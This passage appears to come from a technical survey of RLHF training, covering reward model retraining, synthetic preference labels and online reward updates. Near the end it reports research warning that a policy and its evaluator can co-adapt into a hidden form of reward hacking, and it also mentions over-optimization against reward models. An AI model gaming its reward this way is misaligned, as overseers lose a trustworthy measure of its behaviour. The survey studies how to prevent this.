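Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the previous policy without this problem. Their stronger KL penalty is a likely reason. Its coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in the iterated experiments, where the first policy could over-optimize badly before anyone corrected the reward model.

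Synthetic preference labels cost less than human ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) have the trained policy generate ten responses per prompt and group them by meaning. If at least half share a meaning, the highest-scoring response in that group becomes the preferred response, and a random response from another group becomes the rejected one. They add these pairs to the human-labeled ones, retrain the reward model, and then retrain the policy, starting from the supervised model. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, human raters preferred the resulting policy's answers to a reference model's in 57.4% of comparisons, compared with 55.1% for PPO.

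The labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model ranked two responses. The grouping also excludes open-ended prompts, where good answers differ in meaning and preferences matter most. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the method, it scored below PPO in three of four comparisons, including 57.1% against 62.9% on summaries with Pythia 1B. *West-of-N* (2024) also uses an existing preference model to label the current policy's responses. Such labels let the new reward model train on the current policy's responses, but they can repeat the old model's mistakes on those responses.

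### Updating the reward model throughout training

A system can update the reward model and the policy together instead of waiting for a round to end. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses and a simulated human compares two of them. The system updates the reward model on these 64 labels, then uses it to choose high- and low-scoring responses for the policy update. A separate reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices.

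With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained with 200,000 labels on responses from the starting model. Updating the reward model explains only part of this tenfold saving, because the full method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to select informative pairs. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. Versions that trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, were not competitive.

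Frequent updates alone did not make training stable. Earlier online methods improved and then abruptly got worse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, which slightly raises the probability of all sampled responses. The KL penalty also uses a moving average of the policy's recent weights as its reference, much like a continuous version of the resets.

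Other recent methods try to make it easier to keep the reward model matched to the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small, repeated updates to the reward model using information from the policy itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a judge that writes critiques. At each iteration, the system updates a second model on examples with human feedback, then uses that model to score critiques on the remaining data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking. A few trusted labels from outside the loop might help prevent this, as known answers did for models that judged themselves.

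The loop at Google DeepMind updates labels, reward model and policy in turn. In an asynchronous system, a response could also have an outdated score if the reward model changes while the response waits in the queue. The learner can score it again just before the update, which takes one more pass through the reward model but no new generation. As with a changing AI judge, the system should not mix scores from different versions within a group. Rescoring would not change which policy generated the response, so the policy update would still need its own correction for staleness.
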